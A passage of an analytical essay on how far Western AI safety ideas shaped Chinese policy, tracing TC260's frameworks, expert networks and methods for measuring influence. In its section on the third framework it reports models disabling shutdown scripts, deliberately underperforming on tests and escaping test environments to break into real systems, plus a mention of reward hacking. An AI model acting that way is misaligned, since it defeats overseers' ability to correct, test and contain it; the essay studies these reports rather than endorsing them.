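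CnAISDA has since become more visible in China. In July 2025 it hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Wang Miao (汪淼, 2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that CAICT and others released an expanded set of safety commitments for Chinese companies at the session, adding the prevention of frontier risks to a list from December 2024. One of the speakers headed a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that this agency might be CnAISDA's backer in government. The speech is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't confirm it.

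### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Frameworks from TC260, the standards committee, are easier to trace because the committee has published three versions in three years. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The frameworks show which risks officials accept as part of AI safety, though they are not laws.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last is that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. Self-replication and power-seeking were both among the red lines in the Beijing dialogue's March 2024 statement. But TC260 had already mentioned self-replication in its February 2024 technical document, so it can't have taken that idea from the Beijing statement. Self-awareness wasn't among the red lines, and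 is closer to the "autonomous consciousness" in the 2021 Chinese paper.

The passage on weapons has a more obvious source. Its English version closely matches the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

| Biden's executive order, 2023 | TC260's framework, 2024 |
|---|---|
| "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" |
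| "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons |
| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

Two committees working independently would be unlikely to choose the same four verbs in the same order and then describe cyberattacks in the same terms, even if they worried about the same weapons. A translator who knew the American text might have echoed some of its phrases, but is unlikely to have invented the list. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that the drafters used Biden's order or a text based on it. If wording this close had a 50% chance of appearing in that case and a 1% chance otherwise, finding it would raise the probability to about 93%. These figures are invented, but almost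 any reasonable ones would also raise the probability.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* describes this version as giving "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. That is fair for weapons, since TC260 tells developers to remove sensitive weapons data from training material and asks for better tracing of how people use AI systems. The description seems generous for loss of control, because the countermeasures for that group of risks deal with discrimination and emergency controls in important sectors, and none specifically addresses a system that copies itself or seeks power.

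*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) dates the second version to 15 September 2025. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the wording of the two versions. TC260 now described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival.

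The "leap" resembles the "intelligence explosion" that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and Bostrom later made famous. By 2025, though, a Chinese drafter could have found the idea in the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues. The drafters again took up ideas about the risk more than ideas about the remedy. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, the only proposal on the misuse of open-source models was to strengthen assessments of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

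TC260 relied much more on what AI systems had reportedly done in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) than in earlier versions. The committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, and that AI development might outrun human control. It also listed unauthorised behaviour among the ordinary safety risks of models, whereas in 2024 it had treated loss of control as a future possibility.

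| What TC260 describes in 3.0 | Similar earlier report |
|---|---|
| A model disables a shutdown script and keeps working | Tests of OpenAI's o3 by Palisade Research, an American group, in 2025 |
| A model recognises a test and deliberately performs worse | Experiments by Apollo Research, a British group, in 2024 |
| A model escapes a test environment and breaks into a real system to improve its score | OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 |

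TC260 attributes all three only to "industry reports" (业界相关报道), so the matches are inferences, though probably correct because the details agree so closely. By 2026, Western safety research seems to have given TC260 evidence as well as concerns. Experimental results may spread more easily than arguments, since an official who finds Bostrom's ideas far-fetched can still be alarmed by a model that edited its shutdown script.

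Chinese sources could explain much of the rest. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and two other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a major standards body published a 90-page study of agents around the same time, mapping 11 threats. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, bypassed a British testing environment in August, so officials then had a domestic example.

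Some of the framework has little to do with Western safety writing. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists concerns in version 3.0 that it says American documents lack, such as ideological security, "information cocoons" and damage to cultural diversity. It singles out the treatment of foreign export controls as a safety risk. The framework has included that item since 2024, when TC260 complained of countries that "maliciously disrupt" the supply of chips. The committee has added frontier risks to an older list of Chinese concerns and removed little from it.

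### Measuring the human links

A few people connect the foreign meetings to Chinese policy.

| Person | International role | Role in China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founder of IDAIS; senior adviser to Bengio's 2024 report on AI safety | Tsinghua dean whom Xi has publicly praised |
| Xue Lan | Signed two of the first three IDAIS statements | Adviser to the State Council; chaired the committee behind the 2021 document |
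| Zeng Yi | Signed the 2023 extinction statement; sat on the UN's AI advisory body | Member of a national AI governance committee |
| Fu Ying | Took part in long-running talks with American think tanks | Former vice foreign minister; announced CnAISDA |
| Zhou Bowen | Member of the Singapore Consensus steering committee | Chairs TC260's AI safety working group |

Yao, Xue and Zhou all earned doctorates in the United States. But a table like this makes the links look stronger than they are, because it includes only people chosen for having both kinds of role. A fairer test would be to calculate what proportion of all the people who drafted a policy document had studied abroad, written with Western safety researchers or joined an international panel. The researcher would then do the same for a document on an unrelated subject, such as data centres. Similar proportions would suggest that foreign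 ties are common among China's elite in general, rather than particular to people working on AI safety.

TC260's third framework would suit this test because it ends with acknowledgements, which someone could compare with the lists of IDAIS signatories. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee organised the work with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data centre under the internet regulator, as well as companies and research institutes. OhmyNews puts the number of organisations at 26.

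Zhou is the most direct known link between the international meetings and TC260. According to Concordia AI, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at his working group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026. Because the group was new that month, he could have influenced the third framework through it, but not the first two, which already included loss of control.

Shared authorship is the easiest link to count, but it is also easy to overcount. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, so membership partly reflects a government's choice. Zhou, Xue and Yao helped steer *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. Yao and Xue also appear on the 2023 paper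 with Bengio and on IDAIS statements. Adding up the documents would count Yao and Xue several times, so it is better to count each person once and record how often each pair worked together.

Even a correct count shows only that the two sides had contact. To find influence in either direction, researchers would have to compare drafts and see who proposed each passage.

The policy figures are also not typical of the people who build China's models. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank, is the best-known count of where AI researchers trained. It used NeurIPS papers to identify roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. In 2022, 47% of them had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while 42% worked in the United States. More of China's best researchers were building careers at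 home, but many still worked alongside Americans.

DeepSeek shows the same pattern more strongly. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers more than 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China. If Western safety ideas spread mainly through foreign training, they should have reached Tsinghua's policy scholars more easily than DeepSeek's engineers. But the engineers read English-language papers every day, and an American doctorate in machine learning needn't include any AI safety. Neither study records whether a researcher had worked with anyone in AI safety, which would be more useful to know.

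Some of the people who describe these links also take part in them. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the history of CnAISDA, contributed to the International AI Safety Report. In July 2026 Concordia ran a forum at the World AI Conference, where the speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Xue. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* quotes Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks". Tse knows both groups well, but he mostly meets the experts who come to events like this forum. A researcher should treat his view as a participant's testimony and trace the important claims to the Chinese documents.

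### Statements made for foreign ears

A common objection is that Chinese statements about AI safety are diplomacy. CnAISDA fits that description well. It launched in Paris, Fu publicised it in an English-language newspaper, and in mid-2025 its website existed only in English. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, although they believe the experts' own concern is genuine. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who considers China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments "low".

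What Chinese officials say also changes with the occasion. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about American researchers' warnings, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited TC260's new framework. Yet The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold China back. The same column quotes Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks".

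The usual reply is that many of the warnings are in Chinese and address Chinese audiences. This is true of most of the speeches that Logogram collected. The official account of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. TC260 launched the third framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, ten days before a summit between Xi and Trump. It had released the second version during the same event a year earlier, when no such summit was approaching, so the summit may not explain the timing.

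Comparing the two language versions of a document is a better test than counting Chinese speeches. If the warnings were only for foreigners, they should be weaker or missing in the Chinese version.

| Document | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's name | Puts safety before development | Puts development before safety |
| CnAISDA's launch document, on what countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance |
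| The same document, on "catastrophic or existential" risks | Calls for "early warning thresholds" | Calls for early warnings, without thresholds |
| TC260's first framework, on loss of control | States that there is a risk | States that the risk can't be ruled out |

The Chinese versions describe the danger a little more cautiously and are keener on development, so the drafters adjusted their tone for foreigners. But the Chinese and English versions both mention the danger. Chinese officials who read the launch document would learn that AI might threaten human existence, and those who read TC260's framework would learn that it might compete with people for control.

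Even an insincere statement can be evidence of influence. If officials adopted the idea of loss of control only to win a seat at foreign meetings, Western writing still helped shape what their documents covered. Sincerity matters more for how officials act, because those who only wanted the seat have little reason to enforce the framework once China has the seat.

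## Telling influence from independent discovery

TC260's passage on weapons is so close to President Biden's executive order that coincidence is hardly possible. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Chinese researchers could cite Western safety papers, meet their authors and write about the same dangers even if the Western work had changed nothing. Scientists often reach the same result separately. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus of Newton and Leibniz.

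To show influence, a researcher has to estimate what Chinese authors would have written without the Western text. Nobody can observe that, but the researcher can approximate it by looking for places where rival explanations predict different things, or by comparing otherwise similar people with and without access to the text.

### Other explanations for a resemblance

The simplest alternative to influence is that Chinese and Western researchers ran into the same technical problem. Anyone who trains a system with rewards may find that it earns them without doing the task as intended. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek said it avoided using a neural network to score answers in part of the training because such a scorer might suffer from "reward hacking" at large scale. The term comes from the English-language literature, but DeepSeek's engineers could have noticed the behaviour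 in their own training runs without reading any safety papers.

If Chinese and Western research resemble each other because laboratories face the same problems, each laboratory should start studying a kind of misbehaviour soon after its own models show it, whatever its staff have read. Some laboratories should write about a problem before their own models show it if the resemblance comes from reading. Shared arbitrary details also suggest influence, because two groups that face the same problem will probably choose different names and test cases. If a Chinese paper tested for goal misgeneralisation by moving a coin from the end of a video-game level, for example, the idea almost certainly came from Langosco and colleagues.

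Chinese and Western authors may also have drawn on the same older source. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. China had its own connection to cybernetics through Qian Xuesen, who published *Engineering Cybernetics* in the United States in 1954 and moved back to China the following year. Science fiction about rebellious robots is also popular in both countries.

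A comparison of Chinese and Western texts should give most weight to what the Western authors added to earlier ideas about AI. A Chinese warning that machines may take control could come from Turing, but one that mentions the "treacherous turn" needs a later source, because Bostrom coined the term in 2014. Scholars have the same difficulty when they work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied. They ignore whatever all the copies inherited from the original and look for changes that only some of them share.

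A shared event can make two communities change direction together. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in 2017, and people in both countries drew conclusions about where AI was heading. If such an event caused the interest in safety, that interest should have risen at about the same time wherever the news arrived, including among people who had read none of the Western books. The lead–lag test can't rule out a shared cause, as the example of ChatGPT showed, and the agent break-ins of 2026 will cause the same problem for studies of this year's papers. If researchers in a third country saw the same news, had little contact with the Western literature, and changed their topics just as much, the event is probably the better explanation.

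An author who submits to an American-run conference may add Western papers because the reviewers expect them, which would explain the paper's references but not its ideas. Something similar can be measured in patents, where inventors choose some of the citations and patent examiners add others, which the inventor may never have seen. Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, compared the two kinds within the same patents. Inventors' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' citations to match the citing patent's country of origin. For American inventors, they were 25% more likely to match its state or metropolitan area. The inventors evidently knew more about work done nearby, and a count that mixed the two kinds of citation would have understated this.

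Research papers don't indicate which references influenced the work and which were added to satisfy reviewers. A researcher could compare a paper's first preprint with the published version and treat references that appear only in the published version as doubtful evidence of influence. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so the researcher can check which papers a reviewer asked for. Neither check detects references that authors add before submitting because they expect reviewers to request them. To look for these, the researcher could examine what the same group cites when it writes in Chinese. If most of the Western references are missing there, many were probably included for the reviewers, though the group could still have learned its ideas from the works it leaves out.

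### What happened when access changed

Even when citations are genuine, the direction of cause is unclear. A VoxEU column on science during the First World War points out that papers citing the best recent research are more likely to become hits themselves, but that this might only be because very productive scientists cite one another, as the quantum physicists of the 1920s and 1930s did. Similarly, the Chinese groups that cite the most Western safety work may be the ones that would have studied safety anyway. Occasions when something outside science cut off or opened up access to foreign ideas provide better evidence.

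Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the First World War for this purpose. The war split the scientific world into the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Afterwards, the Allies kept German and Austrian scientists out of most international meetings, a boycott that formally ended only in 1926. The paper uses date stamps in Harvard's library to show how much the war delayed access to journals. Before the war, one German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

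They then examined the references in 35,126 papers from leading journals between 1905 and 1930, counting only citations of work from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of references to research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share to research from home, a drop of about 85%. The share to foreign research from the scientists' own side fell by only seven points. The similarity of the papers' titles to titles from the enemy camp also fell, by about half a standard deviation relative to titles from home. Papers from neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden showed neither change, so a worldwide disturbance to science is an unlikely explanation.

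Iaria and colleagues checked whether scientists had read the enemy's papers but refused to cite them. They looked at citations of work published before the war, which every side already had in its libraries. Those citations did not fall, so they concluded that most scientists didn't know about the newer research. This is persuasive, though perhaps not conclusive, since resentful scientists might have kept citing older standard works while ignoring their enemies' latest results. But leaving out the chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused the most resentment, made little difference.

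The most useful comparison for the Chinese case is between American biochemists, who had relied heavily on German research, and American biologists, who had relied more on work done at home. Both groups lived through the same war. Iaria and colleagues estimate that biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if they had been affected only as much as the biologists. Losing access to foreign work therefore changed what scientists produced as well as whom they cited.

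By 1927 German journals reached Harvard almost as quickly as they had before the First World War, but citations between the two sides had not fully recovered by 1930. Access to foreign papers is therefore not enough to make scientists use them. Chinese researchers can open almost any Western safety paper today, but that doesn't mean they read them all.

In "Book Translations as Idea Flows" (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin used data on about 800,000 book translations to study how translation flows changed when Communism collapsed in Eastern Europe. Translations from Western languages into those of the former Communist countries rose about fivefold and reached the usual level between Western countries, while translations among the Communist countries' own languages fell by two-thirds. The recovery was complete in the sciences but only partial in subjects such as history. The study shows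 that the end of Communism increased access to Western books, but it did not measure what readers did with them.

### Matched controls

A researcher can look for influence by comparing papers that cite a text with similar papers that don't. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) developed this method for patents in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, to find out whether inventors learn more from people nearby. A patent from Detroit might attract many citations from Detroit simply because the car industry is there, so they paired each citing patent with a control, a patent for similar technology that did not cite the original. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original.

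Jaffe and colleagues studied two groups of American patents, with 950 and 1,450 originals. Patents that cited an original came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original more often than control patents did. The difference was clearest for metropolitan areas and faded over time. They took the difference as evidence that knowledge spreads locally, because the controls accounted for where each industry was already concentrated.

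The result depends on how similar the controls are. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that Jaffe and colleagues had matched each control to the citing patent but not to the original. The patent office's broad technology classes can each cover many different inventions, so the control might have little to do with the original, and there would be no reason to expect it to come from the same city. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2017) report in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* that the effect within the United States disappeared when Thompson and Fox-Kean used stricter controls.

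Jaffe and his co-authors replied that the new sample was too small. Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with 44,016 patents from 1976, compared with Thompson and Fox-Kean's 2,724, and still found no effect within the country under the strictest controls. For patents granted in 1986, 1996 and 2006, however, citations were more local than the controls at every level, and the gap grew over time. Citations became more likely to come from home during this period, even though similar inventions became more likely to come from abroad. The choice of controls can therefore make an effect disappear, but it doesn't explain the preference for home research in the later patents.

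The same method could test whether contact with Western safety researchers affects what Chinese laboratories cite. The table uses invented figures for a Western paper on reward hacking.

| Chinese papers (invented figures) | Share from laboratories that had hosted Western safety researchers |
|---|---|
| Papers that cite the Western paper | 30% |
| Controls from anywhere in AI safety | 12% |
| Controls on reward hacking | 27% |

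Contact seems to make a difference of 18 percentage points with the broad controls, but only three with the narrow ones. The broad controls include papers on toxic language and fairness, and the laboratories that write those papers may have had no reason to invite a specialist in reward hacking.

Narrower controls are not always better, though. If Chinese laboratories study reward hacking because of Western writing, then the controls on reward hacking also exist because of it, and the comparison will miss that influence. I would publish the results from both the narrow and the broader controls. The narrow controls test whether contact affected citations among people already working on the problem, but can't show why those people chose it.

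### A before-and-after test for translated texts

A translation gives Chinese researchers easier access to a text from a known date, so its influence can be studied with the same reasoning as in the historical studies. The researcher chooses a safety topic whose main text was translated into Chinese and a similar topic whose main text was not, then counts Chinese papers on each before and after the translation. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

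| Papers per 1,000 Chinese AI papers (invented) | Before the translation | After the translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with a translated text | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Topic without a translated text | 2 | 4 | +2 |

estimated effect = (6 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 2 papers per 1,000

The other topic grew by two papers without a translation, perhaps because of ChatGPT or new government funding, so the researcher attributes only two of the four additional papers to the translation. With a simple before-and-after comparison, the researcher would attribute all four to it. The lower estimate assumes that both topics would have grown equally if nobody had translated anything. The researcher can't check that directly, but can check whether they grew equally in the years before the translation.

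The translated and untranslated topics should also start at about the same size. If the translated topic grew from 2 to 6 papers per 1,000 and the untranslated one from 4 to 8, the estimated effect in papers per 1,000 would be zero, although the translated topic had tripled while the other had only doubled. The researcher has to decide in advance whether to compare numbers of papers or rates of growth.

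Russell's *Human Compatible* is probably the best candidate among the translated books, because its Chinese edition appeared in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The topic to track would be machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Debate could serve as the comparison topic, provided nobody had translated its main papers. In debate, which OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The count should probably exclude papers from the first year after the translation, since research takes time. The real numbers for both topics are likely to be far smaller than the invented ones.

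The most serious problem is that some Chinese researchers read English. Russell and his colleagues had published technical papers on the idea by 2016, and a Chinese researcher who read them then did not need to wait for a translation. Such readers would make the estimated effect too small. A result of zero could mean that Western writing had no influence, or that it had already influenced researchers who read it in English years earlier.

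One remedy is to run the test separately for authors who publish only in Chinese and those who also publish in English. If the effect were 3 papers per 1,000 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the translation would be a plausible cause, because the effect would be larger among those who needed a translation. An equal effect in both groups would suggest that something else had made the topic popular.

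Publishers follow demand, so a translation may be partly a result of the growth in research that the test attributes to it. If Chinese papers on the translated topic began to outpace those on comparison topics two years before the book came out, that would be a strong reason to distrust the estimate, although drafts and advance publicity can have some effect before publication. Books whose translations were delayed would make better comparisons than books nobody wanted to translate, because publishers chose the delayed books too, and a rights dispute or a translator's illness has little to do with what researchers find interesting.

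The number of papers matters less than the number of translations. With 5,000 Chinese AI papers in each period, the invented rates give only 70 papers on the two topics over both periods, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3 papers per 1,000. With 20,000 papers in each period, it narrows to 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes zero. But this interval covers only the chance variation in counting papers. One large grant or an energetic professor could also make a topic grow by two papers per 1,000, and if only one topic had a translation, counting more papers would not separate that growth from the translation's effect.

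Adding more untranslated topics strengthens the evidence. Suppose one translated topic grows faster than 19 untranslated ones. If translation had no effect and every topic was equally likely to grow fastest, this would happen one time in 20, which only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence would be much stronger if four translated topics each grew faster than a separate set of four untranslated ones, because the chance of that is (1/5)⁴, or one in 625. However, China has only a handful of translated books on AI safety, and they overlap too much to count as four separate trials.

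Two smaller problems could create or exaggerate an effect. A translator may introduce a Chinese term that researchers then adopt for work they were already doing. A keyword search would find more papers after the translation even if the amount of research hadn't changed, so people need to classify the papers by subject. Researchers might also move from the untranslated topic to the translated one. If both topics would otherwise have reached 5 papers per 1,000, and the book moved one paper per 1,000 from the untranslated topic to the translated one, the test would show an effect of 2 even though the translated topic had gained only 1.

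If the test avoided all these problems, a positive result would show that translating a text into Chinese led Chinese researchers to write more about its subject, which is influence on their agenda. It would not show that they accepted the author's argument, since some of the new papers might dispute it, or that any company changed a model because of the text.

A translator could remove most of the selection bias by choosing texts at random. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley did something similar with Wikipedia in a 2018 study. They commissioned new chemistry articles, posted a randomly selected half and held back the rest. The language of later research papers moved closer to the posted articles than to those held back. Concordia AI, or anyone else who translates safety papers into Chinese, could list 40 papers, translate 20 at random and compare how many Chinese-language papers took up each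 subject over the next few years. This would cost little more than translating 20 papers normally does, but the other 20 would have to stay untranslated, which is hard to guarantee when machine translation is cheap.

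## Testing whether the two communities treat capability and risk differently

If Chinese researchers weigh capability and risk differently from Western researchers, they could draw different lessons from the same Western safety papers. One common account of the difference, which appears in a September 2026 Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia's website, is that Americans debate whether frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Chinese policymakers generally treat it as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

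This compares a public debate in one country with officials in the other, so it is weak evidence about researchers. To show that the two research cultures differ, someone would have to find habits and assumptions that researchers in one country share and would keep under different regulations, with more chips, or in a different market.

### Variation between countries and inside them

Two countries can have different averages even if most of the disagreement is among people in the same country. A simple measure is

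share between countries = variation between national averages ÷ total variation

The denominator is the sum of each company's squared distance from the overall average. The numerator is the same sum, but with each company's score replaced by its country's average. The share is 0 if the national averages are equal, and 1 if companies in the same country all have the same score.

The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. The table gives the overall scores from December 2025, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1.

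| Company | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (owner) | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 |

The American companies average 1.87 and the Chinese companies 1.04. Differences between the two countries account for about 39% of the variation in scores, and differences among the American companies account for nearly all the rest. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is much larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and Meta and xAI scored about the same as the Chinese companies.

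The national gap in scores probably isn't due to chance. Of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight companies, only one has a lower average than the three Chinese companies (swapping Z.ai for Meta), so a random pick would score this low or lower about 4% of the time. But these eight companies aren't a random sample. The three high scorers also had some of the most capable models and a lot of money, and the experts were grading against a Western organisation's idea of good practice.

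A single index combines beliefs, research topics and conduct, which need to be tested separately. Huang Tiejun, for instance, signed the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" while heading a laboratory that did little safety research.

### What surveys show about beliefs

Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and compared their answers with those from earlier polls of American adults by YouGov, Ipsos, Rethink Priorities and others.

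| Opinion | Tsinghua and Peking students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| Not very worried about AI's effects on their own lives | 49% | 72% |

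The students in Beijing were far more optimistic about AI than the Americans. Differences in question wording can't explain the whole gap, because Ipsos ran the same survey in many countries in 2022 and found that 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 35% of Americans. Male and female students differed by only seven points.

Despite their optimism, the students still cared about safety. Most wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. In the last row of the table, the Americans are the less worried group.

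The questions about extinction are harder to interpret. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking isn't distinctively Chinese. When the students ranked the dangers of AI, existential risk got the second-largest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

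Survey wording can affect answers as much as nationality does. American support for regulation varies by 27 percentage points between polls, and the highest American figure is only three points below the Chinese one. In China, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI found that about a third of respondents supported some kind of six-month pause, but 91% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

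Corvino and Li also compare young people at elite universities with American adults of all ages, most of whom answered about a year earlier. Students at MIT and Stanford would be a better comparison. The Beijing students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some of them cautious in answering the questions on regulation and cooperation. Corvino and Li warn against extending the results to the rest of China.

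The best-known regional comparison of AI researchers comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for a 50% chance was 28 years among those with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. Zeng's centre later surveyed AI-related fields in China, but its respondents included students as well as scholars. Corvino and Li report that 76% of them thought "strong AI" was achievable, though most didn't expect it before 2050. The first survey suggests that Chinese researchers expect unusually fast progress, while the second suggests a fairly slow timeline. Both are too old to show what people think after the last three years of progress.

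A new survey should ask authors at the same conferences the same questions in the same month, and record where they trained and where they work. People who have moved are the most useful respondents. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel took this approach in a 2007 study of UN diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking fines. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid under the same lack of enforcement, so some of the difference must have come from their home countries. If researchers who trained in China and now work in California still think about AI risk as their former classmates in Beijing do, that would be evidence that culture shapes their views. If they think like the Californians, their employers and surroundings are a better explanation, though people who agree with Californians may also be more likely to move there.

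### Chinese positions in their own terms

Surveys written in the West ask Chinese respondents about Western concerns. They may miss Chinese positions that divide up the subject in another way.

Logogram explains that Zhang Bo of Tsinghua sorts AI into three generations. The first consisted of expert systems, which followed human-written rules and were rigid and limited. The second learns from data, but is not robust, controllable or explainable. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to fix these faults. Bostrom argues that a machine becomes more dangerous as it gets better at what it does, whereas Zhang worries most about machines that work badly, a danger that better science should reduce.

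However, Zhang doesn't expect science to remove the problem of control. He thinks a machine can't become intelligent while remaining completely obedient, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would mean giving it self-awareness, which he considers unnecessary. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to make weapons, but regarded deepfake fraud as already a serious problem. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their faults. His diagnosis closely resembles those of some Western critics, such as the American psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable and need to be combined with explicit knowledge.

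Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees something like machine consciousness as part of the solution, whereas the 2021 paper by Huang and his colleagues treats machine consciousness as a source of danger. In a 2025 paper on "super co-alignment", Zeng and his colleagues argue that imposing human values from outside is not enough to make a superintelligent system safe. They would keep external oversight, with people making the final decisions, but they also want the system to develop self-awareness, reflection and empathy, so that it works out what people need and cares about their welfare. People and AI would then adjust to each other and arrive at shared values for living together.

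Chinese philosophy may not explain this, even though Zeng writes about harmony and symbiosis. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no such background, suggested in the same year that people should give AI something like maternal instincts, arguing that a more intelligent system will look after people only if it cares about them. Stuart Russell also proposes machines that learn what people want through interaction, although he expects only the machine to adapt.

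Disagreement about capability also affects views of risk. In "Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collect statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence. They argue that China is hedging by funding brain-inspired and other approaches as well as language models, while American companies have invested heavily in one method. Zhu Songchun, for instance, compares today's systems to parrots, which repeat what they have heard. He would rather build a crow, which works out how to crack a nut by dropping it in front of passing cars. Someone who shares these doubts about language models has less reason to fear that the next one will escape human control.

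Many Westerners also doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who led Meta's AI research, has long argued that they won't reach human-level intelligence. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American-based society, surveyed 475 researchers for a 2025 report, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have built their businesses on language models. A report about Chinese critics can show what those critics think, but not whether their views are more common in China than elsewhere. Comparing the two communities would require a sample of scientists from China and the United States, chosen without regard to their opinions.

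The Chinese position with the most official support is bottom-line thinking. TC260, the standards committee, makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in its September 2026 framework and calls for tolerance of mistakes in new applications. It also says that people must strictly guard the safety "bottom line" against risks to the public, to national security and to human survival. This amounts to

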